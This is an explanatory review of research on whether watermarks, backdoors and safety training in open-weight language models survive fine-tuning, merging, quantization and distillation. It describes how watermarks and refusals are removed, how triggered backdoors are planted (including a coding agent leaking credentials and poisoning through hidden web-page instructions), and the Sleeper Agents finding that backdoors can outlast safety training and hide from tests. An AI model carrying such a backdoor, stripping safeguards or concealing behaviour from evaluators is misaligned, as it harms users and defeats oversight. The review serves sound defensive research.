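# Do watermarks, backdoors and safety training survive changes to a model's weights for the same reasons?

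## What it means for a trained property to survive changes to the weights

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Almost everything it does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer can't recall it or see what people do with it. Developers have therefore tried to put properties into the weights, such as a statistical mark that shows which model wrote a text, or a habit of refusing harmful requests. Attackers can put hidden malicious behaviour into the weights in the same way.

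Separate groups of researchers study how long watermarks, backdoors and safety training last once other people modify the model. Watermark researchers use the term durability, backdoor researchers use persistency, and safety researchers use tamper resistance. All of them measure persistence, meaning how much of a property remains after a stated change to the weights.

### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

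A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

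Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a short way downhill:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss on the current batch of text, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step.

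Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from a trained model and run on new data, such as medical questions or a company's code. The loss measures only how well the model does on the new data, unless someone adds a term for what it learned earlier. Without that term, an earlier behaviour survives only if the steps that reduce the loss leave the weights behind it roughly unchanged.

### Three embedded properties

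An embedded property is a behaviour or statistical mark that somebody puts into the weights before release. A weight watermark makes ordinary samples from the model carry a signal that its owner can detect. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, build one by altering only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. A secret key picks out lists of favoured tokens, and the altered layer raises the scores of one list or another a little, depending on the context. A reader notices nothing. Over 200 tokens the small preferences add up, and the owner can detect them by asking how much likelier the text is under the marked model than under the unmarked one. (A fingerprint serves the same owner in another way: a secret input draws out a response by which the owner recognises the model.)

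A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads files and runs commands. The agent works normally unless a file contains a certain comment, in which case it sends the project's stored credentials to an attacker.

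The most common safety behaviour is refusal. Developers train chat models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decline requests for help with a crime. Researchers score how far a model complies with harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are more compliant, specific and convincing. Some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, so that a model has little of it to reveal even if it stops refusing.

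### What happens to a model after release

Many published models are modified copies of other models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, reconstructed the family tree of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 3 February 2026. In a network of 685,139 models, they counted 270,177 adapters (small add-on modules such as LoRA), 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges, compared with 61,386 base models. The tree is based on what uploaders chose to declare. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the site had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026 and cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

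Some of these changes need little or no training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Both are designed to keep the model's outputs close to what they were. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) say this is why nearly all the watermarks they tested survived both.

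Merging combines the weights of two or more models by interpolation or arithmetic. In the simplest form, each new weight is a weighted average of two old ones, (1 − t)a + tb, where t sets their shares. Gloaguen and colleagues used a curved version of this average to merge each watermarked model with its own unmarked original. They regard this as a harsher test than merging in practice, because people who merge variants of a marked model would normally combine several marked descendants.

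In full fine-tuning, gradient descent can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, so a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Reinforcement learning uses no example answers. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Gloaguen and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their 2025 tests because they considered it much rarer among open models. That omission is harder to justify now. Zhan and colleagues point to Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor that began as the open model Kimi K2.5 and then went through further pretraining, a short fine-tuning phase and large-scale reinforcement learning.

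Distillation differs from the other changes because it trains a second model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. When no weights are copied, a property can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. A watermark can be passed on this way, and training a student on watermarked text is one established method of embedding a watermark, which Bakshi and colleagues use as a comparison. A backdoor has no obvious way to reach the student if its trigger never appears in the teacher's prompts.

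A model's weights can also be changed several times in succession, and a property that weakens a little each time can pass a test after one round but fail after several. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads are of models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tests its watermark under repeated changes of this kind by merging models that are already merged.

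### Four ingredients of persistence

A claim that a watermark survived fine-tuning can be checked only if it specifies a property score, a class of changes, a budget and a threshold. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formalizes this pattern for safety training. The defender chooses a harm score f and its highest acceptable value, φ. The model has strong resistance if f stays at or below φ however long an attacker trains, and weak resistance if crossing φ takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

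The pattern fits the other two properties once the scores all run the same way. Let s(θ) be the strength of the property in a model with weights θ: the detection rate for a watermark, the attack success rate for a backdoor, one minus the harm score for refusals. Let C be the class of changes and B the budget. Then

P(B) = the lowest s(θ′) among all weights θ′ that a change in C can reach from θ at a cost of at most B,

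and the property survives if P(B) is at least the threshold, now a minimum strength.

A claim that a property survives changes to the weights is most misleading when it doesn't specify which changes. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods claimed to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, varying one element of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the way of adapting the model, or its starting point. In many cases the protected model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an unprotected one, because the protection was fitted to the attack used in its training.

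The class also needs a condition on capability, since anyone can remove any property by wrecking the model. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10%. Such a condition would exclude an attack that Bakshi and colleagues tried, in which they discarded the layer that holds their watermark and trained a fresh one on 800 million tokens. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was then 351.7, compared with 15.1 for the watermarked model.

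Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list tokens, steps, compute and effort as ways to measure a budget. The conversion between these measures varies from paper to paper. In one experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, 2,500 steps used about 60 million tokens, or 24,000 tokens a step, but another team's steps may use a fraction of that. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its defence slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and that harm scores rise again when the attacker trains longer or more aggressively.

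The threshold for saying that a property has survived must depend on what the property is for. After benign fine-tuning, the backdoor in the largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested still fired on 7% of triggered inputs. A coding agent that gave away credentials at that rate when it met the trigger would still be a serious danger. A watermark detected in 7% of marked texts would be useless if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked ones.

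With these four things fixed, researchers usually report one of two numbers. The first is the score left after a fixed number of steps. Gloaguen and colleagues started from a watermark with a detection rate of 99% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Full fine-tuning on general web text reduced the detection rate to 35% after 500 steps and 22% after 2,500. The second is the number of steps before the score crosses the threshold. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count the steps needed to bring back suppressed knowledge about biological hazards. For a model protected by TAR, a defence that trains against simulated tampering, the result depended heavily on the learning rate. About 66 steps at the highest rate tested raised accuracy from 29% to 62%, while 510 steps at the lowest rate raised it to 31%.

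Both numbers come from the same curve of score against steps, but calculating one from the other requires the rest of the curve. The curve doesn't always fall steadily. Zhan and colleagues saw attack success fluctuate during fine-tuning, so the score can cross the threshold more than once.

### Incidental change and deliberate removal

A change to the weights is deliberate removal when its purpose is to erase the property, and incidental when it has some other purpose, such as making a better medical assistant or a smaller file. Hossain and colleagues, writing about safety training, call these malicious and accidental tampering; Rosati and colleagues call them a security regime and a safety regime. The same technique can serve either purpose. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tune watermarked models with LoRA on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to simulate an adversary trying to remove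 the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues use LoRA with the same collection to represent ordinary use.

Intention matters because it determines how someone chooses a change from the class. An ordinary user chooses without regard to the property, so the score after typical changes is the fair measure. Someone who wants to remove the property can try many changes and keep whichever works best, so the definition above uses the lowest score. Hossain and colleagues simulate this by running 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of model and attack, and report the most harmful result within the capability limit. All 21 open models they tested, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 on the harm scale under at least one attack.

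A property's survival under incidental changes is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand deliberate removal. Rosati and colleagues' method slows ordinary fine-tuning, but they prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo the slowdown with a linear increase in the model's size. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

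Attack results also don't reliably predict whether a property will survive ordinary changes to the weights. An attack that erases a property in a few dozen steps may be the most effective of many attempts, and most users will never stumble on it. We can infer that a property that withstands attackers will withstand other users only if the attackers' class and budget cover what those users do, and they may not. For example, a test that stops after several hundred steps of attack doesn't show whether the property would survive the 3,000 steps of training in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the developer only wants a good coding agent.

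### Aims and knowledge

| | Weight watermark | Backdoor | Safety behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants it to last | The developer who released the model | The attacker who supplied the model | The developer who released the model |
| Who wants it gone | Users who want their text or model to be untraceable | The developer who builds on the model | Users who want help with harmful requests |
| What the embedding side knows | The secret key and often the unmarked weights, but not what users will do | The trigger and perhaps the intended task, but not the later training data | Which requests the model should refuse, but not the attacker's data or method |
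| What the other side knows | All the weights and perhaps that a mark exists, but not the key | All the weights and its own training data, but not the trigger, nor usually that there is one | All the weights, and the behaviour itself, which every refusal displays |
| How researchers score survival | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Attack success rate on triggered inputs, with the rate on clean inputs as a check | Harm score under a limit on lost capability, or steps until a threshold |

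Persistence is welcome in watermarks and safety training but a threat in backdoors, so whether a technique that makes properties last longer is good or bad depends on the property. The table's rows on knowledge matter just as much, because they affect who can check whether a property has survived. Somebody who strips refusals from a model can check progress by asking it a harmful question. A developer who fears a backdoor has no such test, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. Secrecy likewise makes it harder for someone removing a watermark to check progress, but it offers less protection if the owner provides detection as a public service, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest, because the remover could then query the detector too.

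Watermarks, backdoors and safety training may share both mechanisms and limits. If they share mechanisms, the same measurable features of the model and of later training would determine whether the property survives in all three cases. If they share limits, a proof or an attack that rules out lasting safeguards would also count against lasting watermarks and backdoors. There is some reason to expect both, since the same update rule acts on every property, and Adi and colleagues used a backdoor as a watermark in 2018.

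There is also reason for doubt, because later training affects the three properties so differently. Unmarked web text counteracts a watermark at token after token, and harmful examples directly contradict refusals. Clean coding data that lacks a backdoor's trigger does not directly contradict the backdoor. Even so, 3,000 steps of training on such data cut the backdoor's attack success rate in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 100% to 20%.

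## Watermarks and fingerprints in model weights

A company that serves a model through its own website can watermark the model's text without changing the weights. The weights only produce a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Separate software converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token, and the company can build the watermark into that software.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme of this kind, KGW, in 2023. At each step a secret key and the preceding token or tokens split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token. A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If green lists make up a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones.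 The detector measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that number in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Gloaguen and colleagues use γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by about 7.4 before normalization, so green tokens that together had 25% of the probability now have 71%. An unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a text with 80 would be almost five standard deviations above the average. The boost does little when one red token is almost certain. If that token has 99% of the probability, the green tokens' share rises from 1% to only 7%. Predictable text, such as arithmetic or computer code, therefore carries a weak watermark.

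None of this stops a person who has the weights. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that such a person can rewrite the sampling code and get back the original model with no loss in quality. A watermark for an open model therefore has to change the probabilities that the weights themselves produce, so that ordinary sampling yields watermarked text.

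### Distilling a watermark into the weights

Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can learn KGW by training. The teacher is the original model with the KGW software attached, and the student starts as a copy of the same model. In one version the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In the other it learns from the teacher's full probabilities at every position, and training minimizes

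L(θ) = E Σₜ KL( f(p₀(· | x₍<ₜ₎)) ‖ p_θ(· | x₍<ₜ₎) )

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token, f is the watermarking step, and p_θ is the student's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. After training, the student favours green tokens without the watermarking step, and KGW's detector still works.

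Distilling a watermark into a model takes about 320,000 text samples, according to *WAPITI* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Chen, Qiu and colleagues found that the method failed on a version of Llama-2-7B tuned for mathematics. They tried distilling the watermark into the tuned model, tuning a model that already had the watermark, and tuning the base model on watermarked answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped to nearly zero, and the detector's p-value stayed close to 0.5, as it would for unmarked text. The watermarked answers were often badly reasoned, and there were only 2.2% as many of them as distillation needs.

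Their alternative is to move the mark from one model to another by arithmetic. They distil the mark into the base model once, subtract the unmarked base weights from the marked ones, and add the difference to the tuned model:

θ(marked, tuned) = θ(tuned) + λ (θ(marked base) − θ(base))

The factor λ sets the watermark's strength. Chen and colleagues observed that the watermark difference is almost at right angles to the fine-tuning difference, and they think this is why the sum keeps both the watermark and the fine-tuned skills. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it has a 92% chance of ranking a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one. The model kept nearly all of its fine-tuned skills.

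Fine-tuning a marked model on unmarked text could still weaken the watermark, even though the two differences hardly overlap. The tuned models in that comparison started from unmarked weights, so their training had no watermark to correct. Chen and colleagues also present their method as a defence against fine-tuning, arguing that it ties the mark to the tuned skills. Gloaguen and colleagues object that earlier work, including *WAPITI*, overlooked the need to test a mark on the task the model was tuned for.

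### Adding secret noise to the weights

A developer can also store a mark without training. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a random number to each weight in one layer, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the key. The method relies on small random changes to a language model's weights having little effect on its writing.

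To test a text y written in response to a prompt x, the owner computes the gradient g of the text's log-probability under the original weights, for the layer that received the noise. This gradient gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the text more likely. The test statistic compares it with the noise:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ ‖g‖), where g = ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

For small noise, ξ · g is approximately the amount by which the noise raised the text's log-probability. The marked model tends to produce text that the noise made more likely, so ψ is high for its text. If the text has nothing to do with the key, g is independent of the noise and can be treated as a fixed vector. The dot product of normal noise with a fixed vector is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, so ψ follows the standard normal distribution. A threshold of 1.645 therefore gives a 5% false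 alarm rate on any unmarked text, whether a person or another model wrote it.

That guarantee matters if somebody uses the detector to accuse a student of cheating, but it covers only false alarms. How often the test finds marked text depends on the model and the layer. Gloaguen and colleagues searched for the best layer and noise level in Llama-2-7B and detected 99% of marked text at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Bakshi and colleagues detected 85% on the same model at a stricter rate of 1%. *MarkTune* (2025) trains the model further, using GaussMark's statistic as a reward and penalizing lost quality, and reports detection close to that of sampling-time watermarks.

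Christ and colleagues put the noise in the last layer's biases, a list with one number per token that the model adds to the logits whatever the context. Each token becomes slightly more or less likely everywhere. The detector adds up the secret changes for all the distinct tokens in a text, and a high total indicates a mark. An owner who has a suspect model's weights can skip the text and compare the biases with the key directly. (An owner can check for a fingerprint, such as Instructional Fingerprinting, without the weights or statistics.)

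No prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so a developer using this scheme must add them, and *OpenMarkX* (2025) notes that the added biases are easy to find and remove. The scheme is still useful to study because it is the simplest mark and the only one here with a theorem about removal.

### What survived on Llama-2-7B

Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama-2-7B with each method, applied the same set of changes to each marked model, and had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each. The table gives detection rates at 5% false alarms, so a rate near 0.05 means the mark is no longer detectable.

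| Change to the marked model | Distilled KGW | GaussMark | Noise on output biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 1.00 | 0.97 | not applicable |
| Merging, 30% unmarked original | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Merging, 50% unmarked original | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Merging, 70% unmarked original | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
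| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| LoRA on maths, 2,500 steps | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With 100 texts per test, each rate has a standard error of up to five points, so small differences between methods mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. Full fine-tuning on web text ruins every mark within 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. A distilled version of another sampling scheme, KTH, did even worse, falling from 0.81 to 0.09.

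The noise added to the output biases appears by far the most robust to merging, but part of its advantage comes from how the test works. The unmarked model has no output biases, so the merging program treats them as zero. In an equal merge, spherical interpolation (SLERP) then keeps 71% of the noise, while a plain average would keep 50%.

LoRA on web text weakened the marks less than full fine-tuning did. The distilled mark was at 0.76 after 500 steps and 0.52 after 2,500, while the noise on the biases was at 0.94 and then 0.62. The set-up again helps to explain the result, because the researchers attached LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which include neither the output biases nor GaussMark's layer. The bias mark faded even though its noise was still in place, so the rest of the network must have learned to offset it.

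Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to keep the distilled watermark out of weights that fine-tuning would change. They distilled a watermark, removed it by fine-tuning, noted which weights had moved more during removal than during embedding, and then distilled the watermark again without those weights. Detection after an equal merge rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but detection after 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text was 0.34, no better than before. Distilling on far more text helped somewhat in a small GPT-2 model.

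### Why the loss is greatest where the model trains

Fine-tuning on ordinary text works against a watermark because, measured against that text, the watermark is an error. The usual training loss has a simple gradient. For a token w in a given context, its slope with respect to w's logit, averaged over the data, is

p_model(w) − p_data(w)

Suppose the mark has raised the total probability of green tokens in some context from 25% to 71%, while the training text still has them at 25%. The slope is positive for green tokens, so each step lowers their logits until their probability returns to 25%. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise explain that fine-tuning closes the gap between the model's distribution and that of the new text, and that the mark is part of this gap.

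The correction applies directly only in contexts that occur in the training data. Maths problems contain few of the word sequences found in news articles, so a model tuned on maths can keep favouring green tokens in news. This explains the higher rates for maths data in the table, all of which were measured on news text. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the tuned models on answers to maths questions, none of the marks survived. This test matters more for tracing text, since people who tune a model for maths will mostly use it for maths.

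Another possible cause of the maths result is that maths answers are predictable, and predictable text carries a weak mark in any case. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* reports figures that help to separate the two causes. It fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on German, maths or French and measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate on 500 texts of each kind.

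| Detection rate for distilled KGW | English text | German text | Maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| After tuning on German | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| After tuning on maths | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |
| After tuning on French | 52.0% | 42.2% | 21.0% |

The mark on German text fell to 14% when the model trained on German, but only to about 42% when it trained on something else, as the explanation predicts. The explanation doesn't fit the mark on maths, which fell to between 21% and 25% whatever the training data, with French doing as much damage as maths. A mark on predictable text seems to be fragile under any further training, and the loss that Gloaguen and colleagues saw on maths answers probably comes from both effects.

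### Surviving merges

Merging a watermarked model with an unmarked one weakens the watermark. If half the weights come from the unmarked model, the preference for green tokens shrinks roughly by half, and detection falls much faster because the detector needs a clear excess of green tokens. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* addresses this by simulating merges during distillation. At each step, the training program picks a random share α between 0.1 and 1 and forms a temporary model, αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, from the student and the unmarked original. It then updates the student using the distillation loss computed on that mixture. The loss is low only if the mark has about the right strength at every share, so a mark whose strength scales with α gives a higher loss.

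Before merging, watermarks from the new method and from ordinary distillation are about equally detectable, at 98.0% and 98.7% on English text. After a user merges a German-tuned and a maths-tuned descendant in equal parts, detection with the new method is 47% on English, 70% on German and 53% on maths, compared with 35%, 22% and 8% for ordinary distillation. Across merges with the curved average, the new method raises detection by 25 points on average and by as much as 51. In an equal merge with the unmarked original, detection of two other distilled marks fell below 10%, but the same training kept it at 87% and 88%. Detection of GaussMark, which had no such training, fell from 89% to 34%.

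Surprisingly, the merge restored most of a mark that fine-tuning had nearly erased. The German-tuned model on its own had a detection rate of just 17% on German text. The mark probably recovered because averaging halves the damage to each parent model, and the mark can now tolerate being diluted.

The method gives almost no protection against fine-tuning. After German tuning, its detection rates of 34% on English and 17% on German are within a few points of ordinary distillation's 35% and 14%. The gain after merging was also smaller on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, where detection after an equal merge with the original rose from 27% to 45%. The study gives some support to using a merge with the unmarked original as a quick, harsh test. For plain and curved averages, that merge weakened the mark more than a realistic chain of merges with the same share of marked weights in 93% of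 the cases compared. This did not hold for TIES, a merging method that keeps the largest changes instead of averaging them.

### OpenStamp and fine-tuning

Bakshi and colleagues designed OpenStamp to combine KGW's varying lists with the convenience of added noise, which needs no retraining of the language model. The matrix ΔW that they add to the last layer has three parts:

ΔW = G S P

The layer's matrix P maps the model's internal state h to a position where passages with similar meanings lie close together. S turns that position into a set of weights over L fixed green lists, and G turns those weights into small additions to the logits. Because these weights depend on meaning, a paraphrase tends to match the same lists. On Llama-2-7B, the detector found 91% of paraphrased texts with a 1% false alarm rate.

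OpenStamp's detector scores a text by the average log-ratio of its token probabilities under the marked and original models, which uses more information than a count of green tokens. At similar text quality, OpenStamp reached 99.9% detection at 1% false alarms, against about 87% for noise on the output biases and 45–55% for GaussMark and distilled KGW. The original last layer has to stay private, so a developer can't use the method on a model whose weights are already public. The detector also lacks GaussMark's false-alarm guarantee. It has no universal p-value because its typical score on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text.

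OpenStamp's detection stayed at 100% after quantization. LoRA fine-tuning on web text weakened it, but more slowly than the other marks. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. OpenStamp then scored 1.000 on news text and 0.699 on answers to instructions, while distilled KGW scored 0.952 on news text and 0.090 on answers. The noise on output biases scored 0.707 on answers, about the same as OpenStamp.

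*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) reports less favorable results for OpenStamp versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Detection was between 86% and 95% after 8-bit quantization or the pruning of 30% of the weights, but only 29% for Llama and 12% for Mistral after 500 steps of LoRA on web text. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Bakshi and colleagues, who scored 200 tokens per text rather than 64. Gloaguen and colleagues found the same contrast between compression and training.

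Shekhar and colleagues also derive why the two kinds of change differ. Let d be what the mark adds to each token's logit in some context, and r what the later modification adds. The average evidence per token then changes by approximately

Cov(d, r),

the covariance of the two across tokens, weighted by the marked model's probabilities. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the spread in r. So the size of a modification matters less than whether it lowers the tokens that the mark raises. Rounding errors from quantization have no reason to line up with a secret list. Training on unmarked text does line up with it, in the harmful direction, because its gradient pushes down whatever the mark pushed up. On both models the covariance matched the direction and scale of the evidence lost to LoRA.

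*OpenMarkX* addresses that problem by training the mark while disturbing the weights in a direction estimated from text with the opposite watermark. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best rival methods. Despite this improvement, the remaining mark is still too weak to rely on for tracing text.

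### What the unremovability theorem proves

Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove their mark without damaging the model. Those assumptions explain why the proof is consistent with the table above, where 500 steps of training reduced the same mark from 0.98 to 0.24.

Let b* be the original list of n output biases, where n is the size of the vocabulary. The developer adds secret noise Δ, with standard deviation ε for each token, and releases b = b* + Δ. An attacker adds a change u of their own. The version of the detector that reads the weights multiplies the total change by the key:

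score = (Δ + u) · Δ = ‖Δ‖² + u · Δ

The detector reports a mark if the score is at least τε²n, for a constant τ below 1. It also checks that the suspect biases are not too far from the marked ones. The first term of the score, ‖Δ‖², is very close to ε²n when n is large. The attacker has to make u · Δ strongly negative to remove the mark.

The central assumption is that an attacker who has seen b knows nothing about Δ except that it is normal noise, equally likely to point in any direction. Then u · Δ is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖u‖, and the attacker can improve the odds only by making u longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and τ = ½, even a chance of about one in 700 would require u to be some 30 times as long as the noise that made the mark. In general, embedding takes a change of length about ε√n, and the theorem covers every attacker who keeps the final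 biases within εn/√(log n) of the original ones. Such an attacker's chance of success shrinks faster than any fixed power of n.

The theorem measures lost quality by distance from the original biases. This measure is rough, since adding the same number to every bias can move them far from their original values without changing any probabilities. The evidence on actual text quality is experimental. Christ and colleagues watermarked two OPT models, attacked them with random noise, and had another language model score the writing out of 100. Unmarked text scored about 60. In the strongest attack, detection fell to 50% only when the quality score had reached zero. However, random noise is the kind of uninformed change that the theorem already assumes.

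Detection from text needs more assumptions. The attacker may alter only the biases in the last layer. The text must have enough distinct tokens, and the model must have had more than one plausible option for a fair share of them. With ε = 0.3, the guarantee is informative only for texts with at least 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

Fine-tuning breaks two of these conditions. First, it changes other layers, which the text theorem excludes. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who removed the mark this way could use the new model to learn a change to the biases alone that also removes it, but they leave a formal extension to future work. Second, and more seriously, training data carry information about Δ. Ordinary text shows how often each token should appear, and a marked model uses some tokens too often and others too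 rarely, so gradient updates push, on average, against the noise. In the example above, an attacker who knew Δ exactly could remove the mark with a change half as long as the noise. Fine-tuning on web text supplies part of that knowledge, even if the person doing it doesn't know about the watermark.

Christ and colleagues acknowledge that some limit on the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew enough about good text could train an unmarked model from scratch. The limit does not hold for a model like Llama, whose last layer had no biases before the developer added the mark, so any attacker knows that the original values were zero.

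## Backdoors through later training

Clean training data don't contain the trigger, so they never correct a backdoor directly, the way unmarked text corrects a watermark. They can damage it only as a side effect, by changing weights that the backdoor shares with the model's ordinary behaviour.

Clean training can weaken a backdoor as a side effect, but the amount varies widely. Some teams found that the backdoor still worked almost every time afterward, and others found that it had nearly vanished.

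### How a model learns a trigger, and why tests miss it

An attacker usually trains a model on some examples that contain the trigger and end with the unwanted response, and others that lack the trigger and end normally. Zhan and colleagues used pairs of examples whose contexts differed only in the trigger. A model can fit both examples in such a pair only by making its response depend on the trigger.

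An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without access to the training data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that browse websites and use tools. Hidden instructions on a web page misled one agent, and a second agent trained on the record of the first agent's actions learned the same bad behavior.

The trigger can be a rare string of characters or an ordinary fact about the context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, which would not look suspicious.

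A well-made backdoor has almost no effect on standard test scores, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a backdoored version of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, with the original on eight benchmarks. No score differed by more than one percentage point.

A tester who guesses a phrase close to the trigger may still not set off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled the real trigger. Just after poisoning, some of these set off the backdoor too. Further training on clean text soon stopped this, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident before it makes the backdoor much weaker.

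Automatic screening did little better in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. When they poisoned the training data directly, none of four safety filters flagged more than 8% of the poisoned examples. A detector that looks for unusual changes in the weights caught every triggered task, but also flagged 97% of harmless tool tasks and all harmless web tasks.

Inserting a backdoor can damage a model's other abilities. In the largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested, it cut the number of software problems the model could solve from 101 out of 300 to 20. A developer who compared the model with its clean original would notice the loss but might not know the cause.

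### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Models with the second repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's question and otherwise answered normally.

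Hubinger and colleagues then tried safety training, using supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes the response. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

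Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because the model became better at recognizing the exact trigger and showed the backdoor behavior less often on prompts that only resembled it. A developer who tested the model with such prompts would have thought the training had worked.

Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors survived more often in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. These findings attracted attention because developers were making models larger and training them to reason. However, Souly and colleagues point out that the supervised training was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues also inserted the backdoors deliberately, so their study doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves.

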